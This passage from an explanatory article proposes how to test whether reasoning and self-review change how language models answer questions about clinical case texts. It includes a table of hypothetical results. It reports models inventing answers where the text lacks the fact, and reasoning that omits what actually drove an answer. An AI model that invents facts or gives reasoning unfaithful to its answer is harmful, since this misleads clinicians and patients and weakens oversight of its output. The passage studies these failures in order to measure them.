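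A summary can also introduce errors, as extracting the facts first seems to have done in Asgari and colleagues' experiments. Such errors may matter less when a model is choosing among four stroke treatments, because it needs only a few facts, such as the time since the symptoms began. The stroke study also excluded cases with incomplete information, so it offers little evidence about what the agents would do if that time were missing.

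### Testing reasoning on its own

A fair test would give current models the same case texts and questions, with the same instruction to reply "not mentioned" when the text has no answer, and vary only the reasoning and self-review. Each model would answer with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with reasoning off followed by a self-review. In a fourth condition, the model would answer a second time without criticising its first attempt, to show whether any improvement comes from the review or just from the extra try. For models whose reasoning users can't switch off, researchers could compare the lowest and highest settings.

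The unanswerable questions need their own score because overall accuracy can hide a harmful change. In this hypothetical result, reasoning leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 270 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 80 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| All questions handled correctly | 350 of 400 | 350 of 400 |

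With reasoning on, the model is better at inferring pneumonia but worse at indicating that the text doesn't mention allergies. False-premise questions should also have their own row, since o1's results suggest that reasoning could help with them even if it makes the model worse at handling other gaps in the text.

For each invented answer, people should also read the reasoning, where it is visible, and record whether it mentioned the missing fact. If it usually did, as in some of the *AbstentionBench* replies, software could compare the reasoning with the answer and hold back any answer that leaves out a doubt found in the reasoning. If the reasoning never mentioned the gap, that check would find nothing, and somebody would have to compare the answer with the case text. However, the 40 cases that Linzmayer and Elhadad selected show that reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced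 an answer.
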